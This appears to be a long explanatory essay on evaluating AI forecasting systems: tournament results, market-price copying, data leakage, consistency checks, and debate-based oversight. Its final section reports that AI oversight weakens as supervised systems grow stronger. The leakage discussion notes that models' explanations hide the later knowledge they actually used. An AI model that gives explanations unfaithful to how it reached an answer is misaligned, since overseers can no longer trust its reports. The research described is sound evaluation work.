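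FRI tested the assumption that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value is the chance, if that assumption is true, of getting a result at least as unfavorable to it as the one observed. It was 0.41 for Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. By convention, researchers reject the assumption only when the p-value is below 0.05. A high p-value doesn't prove equality, because noisy data can hide a real difference. Still, FRI judged the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

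The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024. The AI systems answered different questions later, so FRI has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. In its reply, *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and keep revising their forecasts, and in randomized trials teams have beaten individuals. The lack of discussion and updating is a real weakness in the comparison, though the company has an obvious interest in the result. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

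The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline. In its FutureEval tournaments, a team of professional forecasters competes with a team of the best AI bots every season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than nine times in ten. The bots had been much further behind a year earlier:

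| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals (0 means equal) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A single season's figure is imprecise. Metaculus's 95% interval for spring 2026 ran from −4.87 to 2.37. That summer, four of the ten human professionals still beat every bot. But the gap seen in 2025 has almost closed, and opinion among forecasters has changed with it. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In de Neufville (2026), *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he describes their performance as close to that of humans and notes that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus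 contest that August.

### How much of the score is the market's

On market questions, ForecastBench gives every forecaster the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. A contract priced at 36 cents on the dollar implies that traders give the event a 36% chance. A forecaster might do well just by repeating the price. Good Judgment pointed out that the model GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

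Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, works out how well. FRI's index for market questions is

index = 100 × (1 − √(forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score + 0.0769))

The market's score in the formula comes from its price on the day the forecast is due, and 0.0769 was the average of that score over all the questions in August 2026. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003. The sum under the root is then 0.0596, and the index is 75.6. Here is how that compares with copying:

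| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

A forecaster who always answers 50% scores about 50. The models did hardly better than that when they weren't shown the price, and when they were shown it, they did worse than if they had copied it. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than a forecaster who simply copies the price.

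So most of a typical entry's market score comes from the market, but this is less true of the two forecasters behind the July headline. Cassi AI and the superforecasters both did better than the due-date price (p = 0.004 and 0.017), which was ten days newer than the one ForecastBench had given them. Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the 527 entries in the analysis, but Dominus argues that this correction is too strict because other people had singled out these two beforehand. Resemblance to a price also doesn't prove copying, since two good forecasters with the same evidence should often agree.

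Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s, and the Fed cut rates. This example alone is weak evidence, because a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of 0.006 instead of 0, and one wrong forecast of 100% would cancel more than 150 such gains.

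### From months to decades

All these AI results cover short periods. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 297 questions about events between January and May. ForecastBench adds a system to its main leaderboard 50 days after the system makes its forecasts. Cassi AI's entry is dated 10 May 2026, so its July ranking was based on at most 67 days of outcomes. An AI system's estimate for 2126 would require skill at forecasting a century ahead.

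Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill lasts over longer horizons. Open Philanthropy reports that in an earlier tournament Tetlock helped run, superforecasters were roughly as accurate 375 days before a question closed as they were at 125 days, while ordinary forecasters at 375 days did about as well as chance. Tetlock's nuclear specialists also kept their initial lead. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes similar evidence from crowd forecasts on about a million resolved questions, with horizons from hours to years. Events happened about as often as the stated probabilities implied, though the study found systematic errors in some of the areas with the most serious consequences.

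Tetlock and colleagues went further and extended their results to 100 years. They assumed that the Brier score grows with the horizon t as

Brier score = 1 / (1 + (t/a)^(−b))

where a and b are numbers fitted to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years. A curve of this form through the nuclear specialists' 0.02 at 5 years and 0.05 at 25 reaches about 0.07 at 50 years and 0.11 at 100. For borders, the researchers' curve reaches 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, soon after 50 years.

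The specialists' projected 0.11 is well below 0.25, but beating 0.25 is easy when the event is rare. Over 25 years, a forecast of 12% for every candidate would have scored 0.10. The projection also assumes that accuracy will keep declining as it did between 1988 and 2022, and it extends four times as far as the data. Projecting AI accuracy over a century from two months of results would mean extending 600 times as far as the data.

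Accuracy also declines faster on some subjects than on others. Over the same 25 years, forecasts about nuclear weapons hardly got worse, while forecasts about borders got much worse. A forecaster who has lost little accuracy on one topic could therefore lose it quickly on another. Evaluators don't know which topic a century of economic growth resembles, though the hindcasts of DICE's growth model suggest that it is hard to forecast.

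Short tests can also miss errors that become large later. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, and an AI system puts it at 1%. Detecting that error with the Brier score would take about 3,000 one-year questions. If the risk is the same every year, the chance over a century is

1 − (1 − yearly chance)^100

which is 39% for the true rate and 63% for the system's. A system can be as good as the best humans on every one-year question and still be far off about the century.

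The nuclear-war forecasts from 1997 are a further reason for doubt. Specialists had a better record than generalists at 10 and 25 years, but the two groups' longer-range forecasts were nearly the same. At 50 years, specialists gave a 29% chance of nuclear weapons being used and generalists gave 30%. At 100 years, the figures were 40% and 42%. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that knowing who had forecast better did nothing to narrow the uncertainty about nuclear war by 2097.

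Few people trade on what will happen in 2126, so an AI system that relies on market prices in the short tests would also have to forecast without them. ForecastBench's own models scored 51.5 without market prices, but they are weaker than Cassi AI. Cassi AI's score without prices would be a better guide to its long-range ability than its place on the leaderboard.

Consequence estimates also differ from most tournament questions because they compare two courses of action rather than only predicting what will happen. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but says that forecasters still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds, including conditional questions. Conditional forecasts are harder to score, even when humans make them. Poast gives the example of John Mearsheimer, a political scientist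 who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to war and instability if NATO dissolved. Poast considers the forecast "quite accurate," but it would be safer to call it untested, because NATO expanded instead of dissolving.

A short-range record is still useful for choosing between AI systems, because a system that forecasts badly over two months gives little reason to trust its forecasts for 2126. But forecasting months ahead is easier, and a good score at that range is not evidence of how large a system's errors will be after a hundred years.

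Evaluators could measure the decline directly by asking the same system for forecasts at one, three, ten and 25 years on many topics, without market prices, and scoring each group as it comes due. Tetlock and colleagues have suggested a tournament running from 2024 to 2049, and Good Judgment wants one with a range of horizons and questions from real decision-makers. The one-year results would be informative, but a tournament that started now would not produce its 25-year results until 2051. For faster results, evaluators could have a model forecast from a past date, as long as no information from after that date has leaked to it.

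## Testing AI on a past whose sequel it has not read

Millner and McDermott only had to leave out the later data to hindcast DICE's growth model from 1920. An ordinary language model can't be tested this way, because its training text from the web covers the wars, inventions and elections it would have to forecast. If asked for the chance, as of 1930, of a world war before 1950, it could simply recall the answer. This problem is called leakage, which means that an AI model's training text or search results contain information from after the date at which it is supposed to be forecasting.

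Telling a model to ignore what happened later doesn't solve the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some questions closed before the models' training data ended, and the others closed afterwards. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups, but it removed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It removed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics, perhaps because training text covers elections so heavily.

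The older questions might have been easier, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that were new to both, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead. An evaluator can't detect this leakage by reading the models' explanations. Models trained to reason at length had the largest gaps, yet 98.8% of their explanations did not mention later events.

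### How answers leak

Evaluators can instead test a model only on events that happened after its training data ends. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found that answers still leak to the model in several ways.

The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 collects old questions whose answers are now known, including one from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if she had already died, which makes it no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set had closed early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial for a similar reason.

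Questions written from news reports after the event can be suspiciously specific. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the set it came from.

Search engines also leak later information, even when the user limits the dates. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with COVID-19. The pages may have been that old, but the ranking probably reflected later interest. Other pages carry the wrong date. One dated January 2024 highlighted a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October.

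Finally, a model's stated cutoff may be wrong. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o, and the model responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They could not be sure that the model had been trained on data from after October, because the press had discussed a possible visit that month and the date could have been a guess.

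### Models trained only on old text

A more thorough remedy is to train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. Several teams have done this:

- TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained it on English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library.
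- Ranke-4B, from a team of economic historians, is a family of models with 4 billion parameters each and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.
- talkie is the largest, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained it on English text from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and case law.
- ChronoGPT is a series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes versions that can follow instructions. The one for 1999 leaves more than two decades of later events for testing.

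Most of the models with recent cutoffs come from finance, where leakage makes trading strategies look better than they are. *DatedGPT* (2026) tested a strategy based on news headlines. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 3.20 when each year's headlines went to a model whose training text ended the year before, and 3.65 when the newest model scored the headlines from every year.

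### Enforcing the cutoff

Filtering by library dates alone can't keep later text out of a model's training data. A catalog may date every volume of a journal to the year the series began. Later volumes of the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789, got into TypewriterLM's training text this way, and an early version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) built a collection of Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and found 13 scans from a library of modern editions. Checking the recorded dates had caught none of them.

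Kocur also searched for words that would reveal later text, such as "gestapo". Matches need careful checking, because "Stalin" already appeared as a surname in the press in 1914, and a "1989" in an old encyclopedia turned out to be a misread 1289.

Later knowledge can also enter when developers scan the books or train the model to chat. Levine and colleagues found that modern text-recognition models tend to insert modern facts, so they used older software that makes more mistakes. They also used a current AI model, Claude, to grade talkie's replies during chat training, and admit that this inevitably made talkie's behavior more modern. Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for TypewriterLM's chat training, where every reply could contain only words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of words like "the".

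To audit the cutoff, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 from Wikipedia timelines. They first measured how "surprising" each description was to the model:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes

A byte is about one letter, so a sentence of 100 letters has a probability of about 2^(−100) at a surprise of 1.0 and about 2^(−160) at 1.6. The second test asked models about 1,744 of the events. To count as recalling an event, a model had to give the right year and a true fact that was not in the question.

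| Chat version | Surprise before cutoff | Surprise after cutoff | Recalled before cutoff | Recalled after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1.23 | 1.62 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| talkie | 1.32 | 1.87 | 34.5% | 0.0% |

Surprise rose around each cutoff but stayed roughly flat for a modern model, Llama 3.1, which is good evidence that the cutoffs mostly hold. The low recall of later events is weaker evidence, because TypewriterLM recalled only 6.2% of the events it should have known about. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, then its 0.1% recall of later events means that one or two in every hundred have leaked.

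The recall test also missed known leaks. Levine and colleagues report that talkie has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Even a few sentences about these subjects could spoil a forecasting test by revealing that there was another world war and who lost it.

### talkie's first forecasting measurement

Levine and colleagues used the same measure of surprise to study how well talkie anticipates the future. They calculated the surprise of nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged the results by decade. The average rose after the 1930 cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

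Surprise at a sentence is not a scored forecast, partly because it depends on the wording, so the plateau does not establish that talkie can forecast a few decades ahead and no further. Someone in 1930 might have been confident that people would reach the moon but still have found the word "astronaut" strange. Kocur put older words and words from after 1918 into matching sentences, and the later words were about 3.1 bits per byte more surprising to the largest Polish model. The plateau might therefore mean only that the vocabulary had stopped getting much more unfamiliar.

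To get a forecast from a model's probability for a sentence, we also need to compare it with the probabilities of alternatives. Suppose a model gives a probability of 2^(−60) to the sentence "the two countries sign a treaty" and 2^(−57) to "the two countries go to war". If these were the only possible outcomes and wordings, the model would be giving war a chance of 8 in 9. We couldn't work that out from the surprise of the treaty sentence alone, which is 60 bits. The newspaper's list also contains only things that happened, so we can't use it to find false alarms, where the model expected something that didn't happen.

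Some of the rise in surprise may be unrelated to the future. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, it began shortly before the cutoffs, possibly because people write much of the text about an event years later.

In *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026), Polay, Farr and Jack, two doctoral students in history and one in computer science, object that other researchers can't reproduce the experiment because the talkie team had not released its training data or enough documentation. Polay, Farr and Jack also saw no proof that the model could predict anything. They argue that the published English record overrepresents white, male and elite writers, a bias that would make it harder to forecast, say, the end of the British Empire.

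The criticism is fair, although Luo and colleagues found a similar rise when they tested talkie on their own events. Outsiders can't search the training data for leaks, and chatting with the model is no substitute for a proper test. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie doubts there will be a second world war, even though some facts about that war had leaked into the model.

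Levine and colleagues called their measurement an early attempt and planned better tests and a larger model. They had published no further forecasting results by early December 2026.

Forecasts from models originally trained on text from a known range of years can be properly scored, at least over short periods. In *NoLBERT Calls It*, Vatsal (2026) took a model trained on text from 1976 to 1995 and adapted it to companies' earnings calls up to 2023. The model estimated the chance that executives would say a particular word on their next call. On 70,231 of these questions from 2025 and 2026, its Brier score was 2.7% better than that of a model using only the record of past mentions.

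### What a hindcast over a century could show

An evaluator could measure how accuracy declines over decades by asking TypewriterLM for probabilities of outcomes in 1923, 1938, 1963 and 2013, and could have all the scores within days. With Ranke-4B, the evaluator could compare forecasts from before the First World War with forecasts from just after the Second. Levine and colleagues also want to measure how the decline depends on model size, which could help estimate the errors of larger models.

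The main practical obstacle is that these models are much weaker than current ones. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage, random guessing scores 25%. TypewriterLM scored 36% and talkie 50%, about the same as GPT-2 XL from 2019. Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, scored 66%. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) avoided relying on long conversations with talkie because a model of its size is less able to stay coherent. Asking for the probabilities of fixed answers may work better than asking for essays. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the years from 1831 to 1930. Among the open models, talkie came first when scored on the probabilities it gave to possible answers, but it could not compete with commercial models at writing its own answers.

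Better data would improve models trained only on old text. For the same amount of computation, training on raw machine-read text achieved only 30% of the performance of using human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Models with recent cutoffs have more text to learn from, and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports that such models, with up to 4 billion parameters, come close to ordinary models of similar size. But a fifty-year forecast from a model with a 2015 cutoff can't be checked until 2065.

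If talkie forecast the 1980s badly, an evaluator would not know whether the 1980s were unforeseeable in 1930 or whether talkie was a poor forecaster. An accurate forecast would be more informative, provided leakage could not explain it.

A stronger model would still have only one history to forecast. Suppose an evaluator asks two models, both with 1913 cutoffs, about 300 things that would happen only if a great war broke out, and all of them did happen. One model puts the chance of war at 90% and answers 90% to every question, for a Brier score of 0.01. The other answers 30% every time and scores 0.49. The first looks better on 300 questions, but the evaluator has learned only how the two models did on one event. Paleka and colleagues warn that a forecaster can exploit this by betting everything on one outcome of a major event, which gives an excellent score if that outcome occurs.

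Repeated use would also weaken the test. If developers choose the training methods that best predict the years after 1930, those years become calibration data, and developers cannot generate new twentieth-century outcomes for a second test.

Even a perfect record would not show that a model can estimate the consequences of a decision. Suppose that two models with 1930 cutoffs, free of leaks, forecast US output in 1940 with and without the New Deal, the economic program that Franklin Roosevelt began in 1933. The figures are invented, with actual output set to 100:

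| | With the New Deal | Without it | Effect of the New Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 90 | +10 |
| Model B | 100 | 110 | −10 |
| What happened | 100 | Unknown | Unknown |

Both models forecast the actual outcome perfectly, but they disagree about whether the program helped. Historical data can test only their forecasts of the actual outcome. Comparing similar towns or states that chose differently can sometimes help show the effect of a smaller decision, but not of one that changes the whole world.

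## Checks that do not wait for the outcome

An evaluator can check an AI system's estimate for 2126 without relying on hindcasts, which use models trained only on old text and reveal little about the stronger systems a government would consult today. The evaluator can test whether the system's forecasts are consistent with one another, whether its near-term predictions come true, whether other skilled forecasters reach similar answers, and whether critics find serious flaws in its reasoning. If the system used public data and code, the evaluator can also audit those, as economists did with the Kotz study.

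### Do the forecasts fit together?

Suppose a forecaster in 2024 gave each of the two main US parties a 60% chance of winning the presidential election. At least one figure had to be too high, and anyone could have known this before the election. A trader could have profited from the mistake by selling the forecaster two contracts at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats won and the other $1 if the Republicans won. The trader would have collected $1.20 and paid out at most $1.

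Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten tests on this idea. Four of them are:

| Test | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event happens and that it doesn't add up to 100% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of the same question get the same probability |
| Consequence | If A can't happen without B, then B is at least as likely as A |
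| Conditional | The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both |

They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee against a standard type of automated market. If p is the forecast for an event and q is the forecast for its opposite, then

violation = −2 × ln(√(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q))

If two forecasts should add up to 100% but are both 60%, the violation is 0.04. Any violation of 0.01 or more counts as a failure, and forecasts of 50% and 60% are right at that limit. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but their violation is 0.057, more than five times as large. The formula is stricter near 0% and 100%, which makes sense for rare catastrophes, where a difference of one percentage point can mean a tenfold difference in probability.

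OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation test more than half the time. Models with smaller violations generally had better Brier scores, but the strength of the link depended on the test. The correlation was 0.92 for the conditional test on questions from forecasting sites, but −0.36 for the negation test on questions written from news articles, where the more consistent models did slightly worse. Part of the overall link exists because stronger models do better at everything. On the questions from forecasting sites, a model's error rate on a standard academic exam had a correlation of 0.55 with its Brier score, compared with 0.62 or 0.85 for all ten consistency tests combined, depending on how Paleka and colleagues measured violations.

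They also published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applied these checks to OpenForecaster, the team's small model trained mainly on about 52,000 questions from past news. Training reduced the average violation by 15% on the trading measure and by 4% on a statistical one. (The paper's main text gives 44% and 19%, which don't match its detailed results.) Violations of a test about two events both happening fell by 75%, but violations of the negation test, which requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to sum to 100%, rose by 46%. The same training made the model's forecasts more accurate, so a model can become more accurate while doing worse on a consistency check.

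Forcing a model's forecasts to agree with one another doesn't reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried adjusting a model's forecasts until a trader could no longer profit from inconsistencies among them. The forecasts became more consistent on the tests used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably improve on other tests or in accuracy.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (November 2026). For each question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite and increasingly broad versions of it. A forecaster built on GPT-5.1 answered them all and explained its answers. They trained a smaller model to read the whole set and revise the probabilities. Violations of logical consistency fell by 82–90%, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% without the explanations.

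Some of that gain may come from asking more questions, since averaging ten answers to the original question improved the score by 6.6%. Another method in the comparison, which used a model without special training, removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. All these results come from questions that closed within months.

These tests can't detect an error that runs through all of a system's answers. A forecaster who always says 50% passes both the negation and the paraphrase tests. DICE's figures are also consistent with one another, because they all come from one set of equations, but its growth model failed most of its thirty-year hindcasts.

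The tests still take little effort to run on a consequence estimate. In three separate conversations, an evaluator could ask the AI system for world output in 2126 with the project, world output without it, and the percentage difference. If the answers were $620 trillion, $610 trillion and 3%, they would contradict each other, because the first two figures differ by only 1.6%.

### Early milestones

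Most long-range forecasts imply something about the next few years, which evaluators can check fairly soon. Suppose that one forecaster expects the world economy to grow by 1% a year and another expects 2%:

| Years from now | How much larger the economy is at 2% growth than at 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 25 | 28% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 168%, or 2.7 times as large |

The forecasts differ enormously for 2126, but after five years the gap is small enough for one bad recession to hide. If growth varies at random from year to year with a standard deviation of s, the gap between the forecasts grows in proportion to the number of years, n, while the random variation in output grows with √n. Therefore

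gap in standard deviations ≈ √n × 1% / s

Economists often use 3.6% for s in discounting. At that value, the gap is 0.6 standard deviations after five years and takes about 52 years to reach 2 standard deviations. If s were half as large, the gap would still take 13 years to reach that level.

The calculation also assumes that average growth never changes. A forecaster can be right for decades and then miss a break in the trend, such as the postwar surge in US productivity.

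Total output is an even worse milestone for a single project. If a gain of 3% by 2126 builds up evenly, it amounts to about 0.15% after five years, which nobody could detect. An evaluator should instead ask about the steps that are supposed to produce the gain. For a railway, for example, the AI system should be able to forecast the cost, opening date and first-year passenger numbers. If hardly anyone takes the train, the estimate for 2126 is doubtful, because the later gains depend on people using the railway. If the trains are full, the estimate has passed one test, but the evaluator still knows little about the railway's effect a century later.

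Milestones work better when rival forecasts diverge quickly, as the two time-horizon curves behind "AI 2027" do. If the doubling time stays constant, the length of task that AI can complete grows by a factor of 6.3 in one year and 40 in two. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the factors are 7.7 and 150. Two years of good measurements could distinguish these curves, while distinguishing the two growth forecasts might take half a century.

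### Predicting other forecasters

Nobody will observe the project's effect, so an evaluator can't reward forecasters for getting it right. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding them for predicting each other instead. An organizer divides forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate, then rewards each forecaster more the closer their answer is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to search hard for the truth should do the same.

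The method depends on that expectation. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. A quick search gives an estimate of 100 million, and careful modeling gives 500 million. They win if they all do the modeling and answer 500 million, but they also win if they all answer zero without doing any work. If everyone knows that one of the three will do the modeling, the other two can win only by doing it too.

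The researchers tested the incentive in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for the end of that month. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group had a lottery that ignored accuracy. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average (lower is better):

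| Prizes for | Error of best guess | Error of whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (lottery) | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters made best guesses about as accurate as those of people who tried to predict the outcome (p = 0.40). When participants had to give a whole range of possible values, those who tried to predict the outcome did slightly better (p = 0.03).

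This is good evidence that the incentive makes people try harder, but weaker evidence about forecasts for 2126. The questions closed in less than a month, and the superforecasters were competing for accuracy prizes, which tied their forecasts, the target, to the outcome. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the setup as closer to scoring people against a proxy for the truth than to reciprocal scoring. Two teams forecasting 2126 could be scored only against each other's forecasts.

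A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, first as things stood and then under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The researchers told them to assume that the government imposed each policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. This wording matters because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. A forecaster asked only about deaths "if there is a mask mandate" might give a higher number, even while believing that masks save lives. An evaluator asking an AI system for a consequence estimate should word the question just as carefully.

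The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their pooled median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. That error of about 99,000 was far larger than the biggest policy effect they forecast, somewhat over 40,000 lives saved. The estimated differences between policies could still be right despite the error in the total. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low places for contact tracing and for banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

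Reciprocal scoring also rewards people for sharing the same mistake. Suppose both teams expect the project to raise output by 3%, but one forecaster has found a good reason to expect no effect. If the penalty is the squared distance from the other team's median, the forecaster loses 9 points (3²) for answering 0% and none for answering 3%, and so scores best by ignoring the discovery.

Karger and colleagues recognized this problem and recommended large teams that share information, so that the other team will probably find the same evidence. This helps when the evidence is in an obscure article, but not when the whole profession makes the same mistake. Agreement between climate-economy models can also come from a shared mistake. Two copies of one AI system would be the extreme case, because they could earn nearly perfect scores whatever the truth was.

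The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked people to predict each other's forecasts as well as make their own. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the 20% of superforecasters who predicted others' forecasts best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the 20% who did so worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The best predictors may have understood everyone's arguments better, which would be a reason to trust their lower figures. But people who assume that others think as they do will also score well if their own views are typical. And superforecasters in the same tournament badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

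In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still recommend the method for such questions. They argue it would be very valuable even if the gains were modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

### Checking the reasoning

An AI system can also explain its estimate, and an evaluator can check the explanation step by step. If the explanation has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The conclusion can therefore be quite doubtful even when every step looks convincing.

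*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting an answer only if it passes a set of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. If three independent checks each let through 20% of false claims, only 0.8% (0.2³) will pass all three. This would work well for a sum or a citation, but nobody knows how often a false claim that growth will slow after 2080 would pass.

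The explanation may also have little to do with how the system produced its forecast. In the tests for leakage, for example, the models' explanations almost never mentioned the later events that the models had drawn on. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that a coherent explanation can end in a conclusion that its own steps don't support, and that this is especially hard to notice before the outcome is known.

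**Criticism from a second model.** An evaluator who can't find the flaws in an argument can ask another AI system to look for them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and defended it, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two.

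The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. Where it failed, the judge tended to summarize the objections instead. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single critique provided nearly all the benefit of several rounds of argument, so this check can take little work. But their critics could point to decisive evidence, such as an input that made a program fail, and such evidence is seldom available to a critic of a forecast for 2126.

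A critic may not always have to be stronger than the model it critiques. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that strong models improved when they learned from a weaker model's critiques, though the quality of the critiques was very important.

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them and chose again. In some runs, the judge instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

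| Judge | Exchange | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

Unlike a single adviser, debate clearly helped people, but those who had read one were still only slightly more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing. Their starting score was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Results for AI judges were mixed. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance (p = 0.068), and no method of combining several AI judges significantly improved accuracy.

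One result gives reason to worry about relying on discussion among similar AI judges. In panels of such judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In diverse panels, minorities with the wrong answer were more likely to switch.

The best format also depends on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together instead of competing. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. All such methods may become less reliable as AI improves. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments by Engels and colleagues (2025) in which four kinds of oversight all succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

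Researchers could measure these judges' accuracy only because they already knew the right answers, which they don't have for 2126. An evaluator could still plant known errors in a long-range argument, like the missing minus signs in Tol's survey of climate damage, and count how many the judges find. This would measure how well the judges detect familiar mistakes, but not whether they would notice that a century-long growth forecast rests on a wrong idea.

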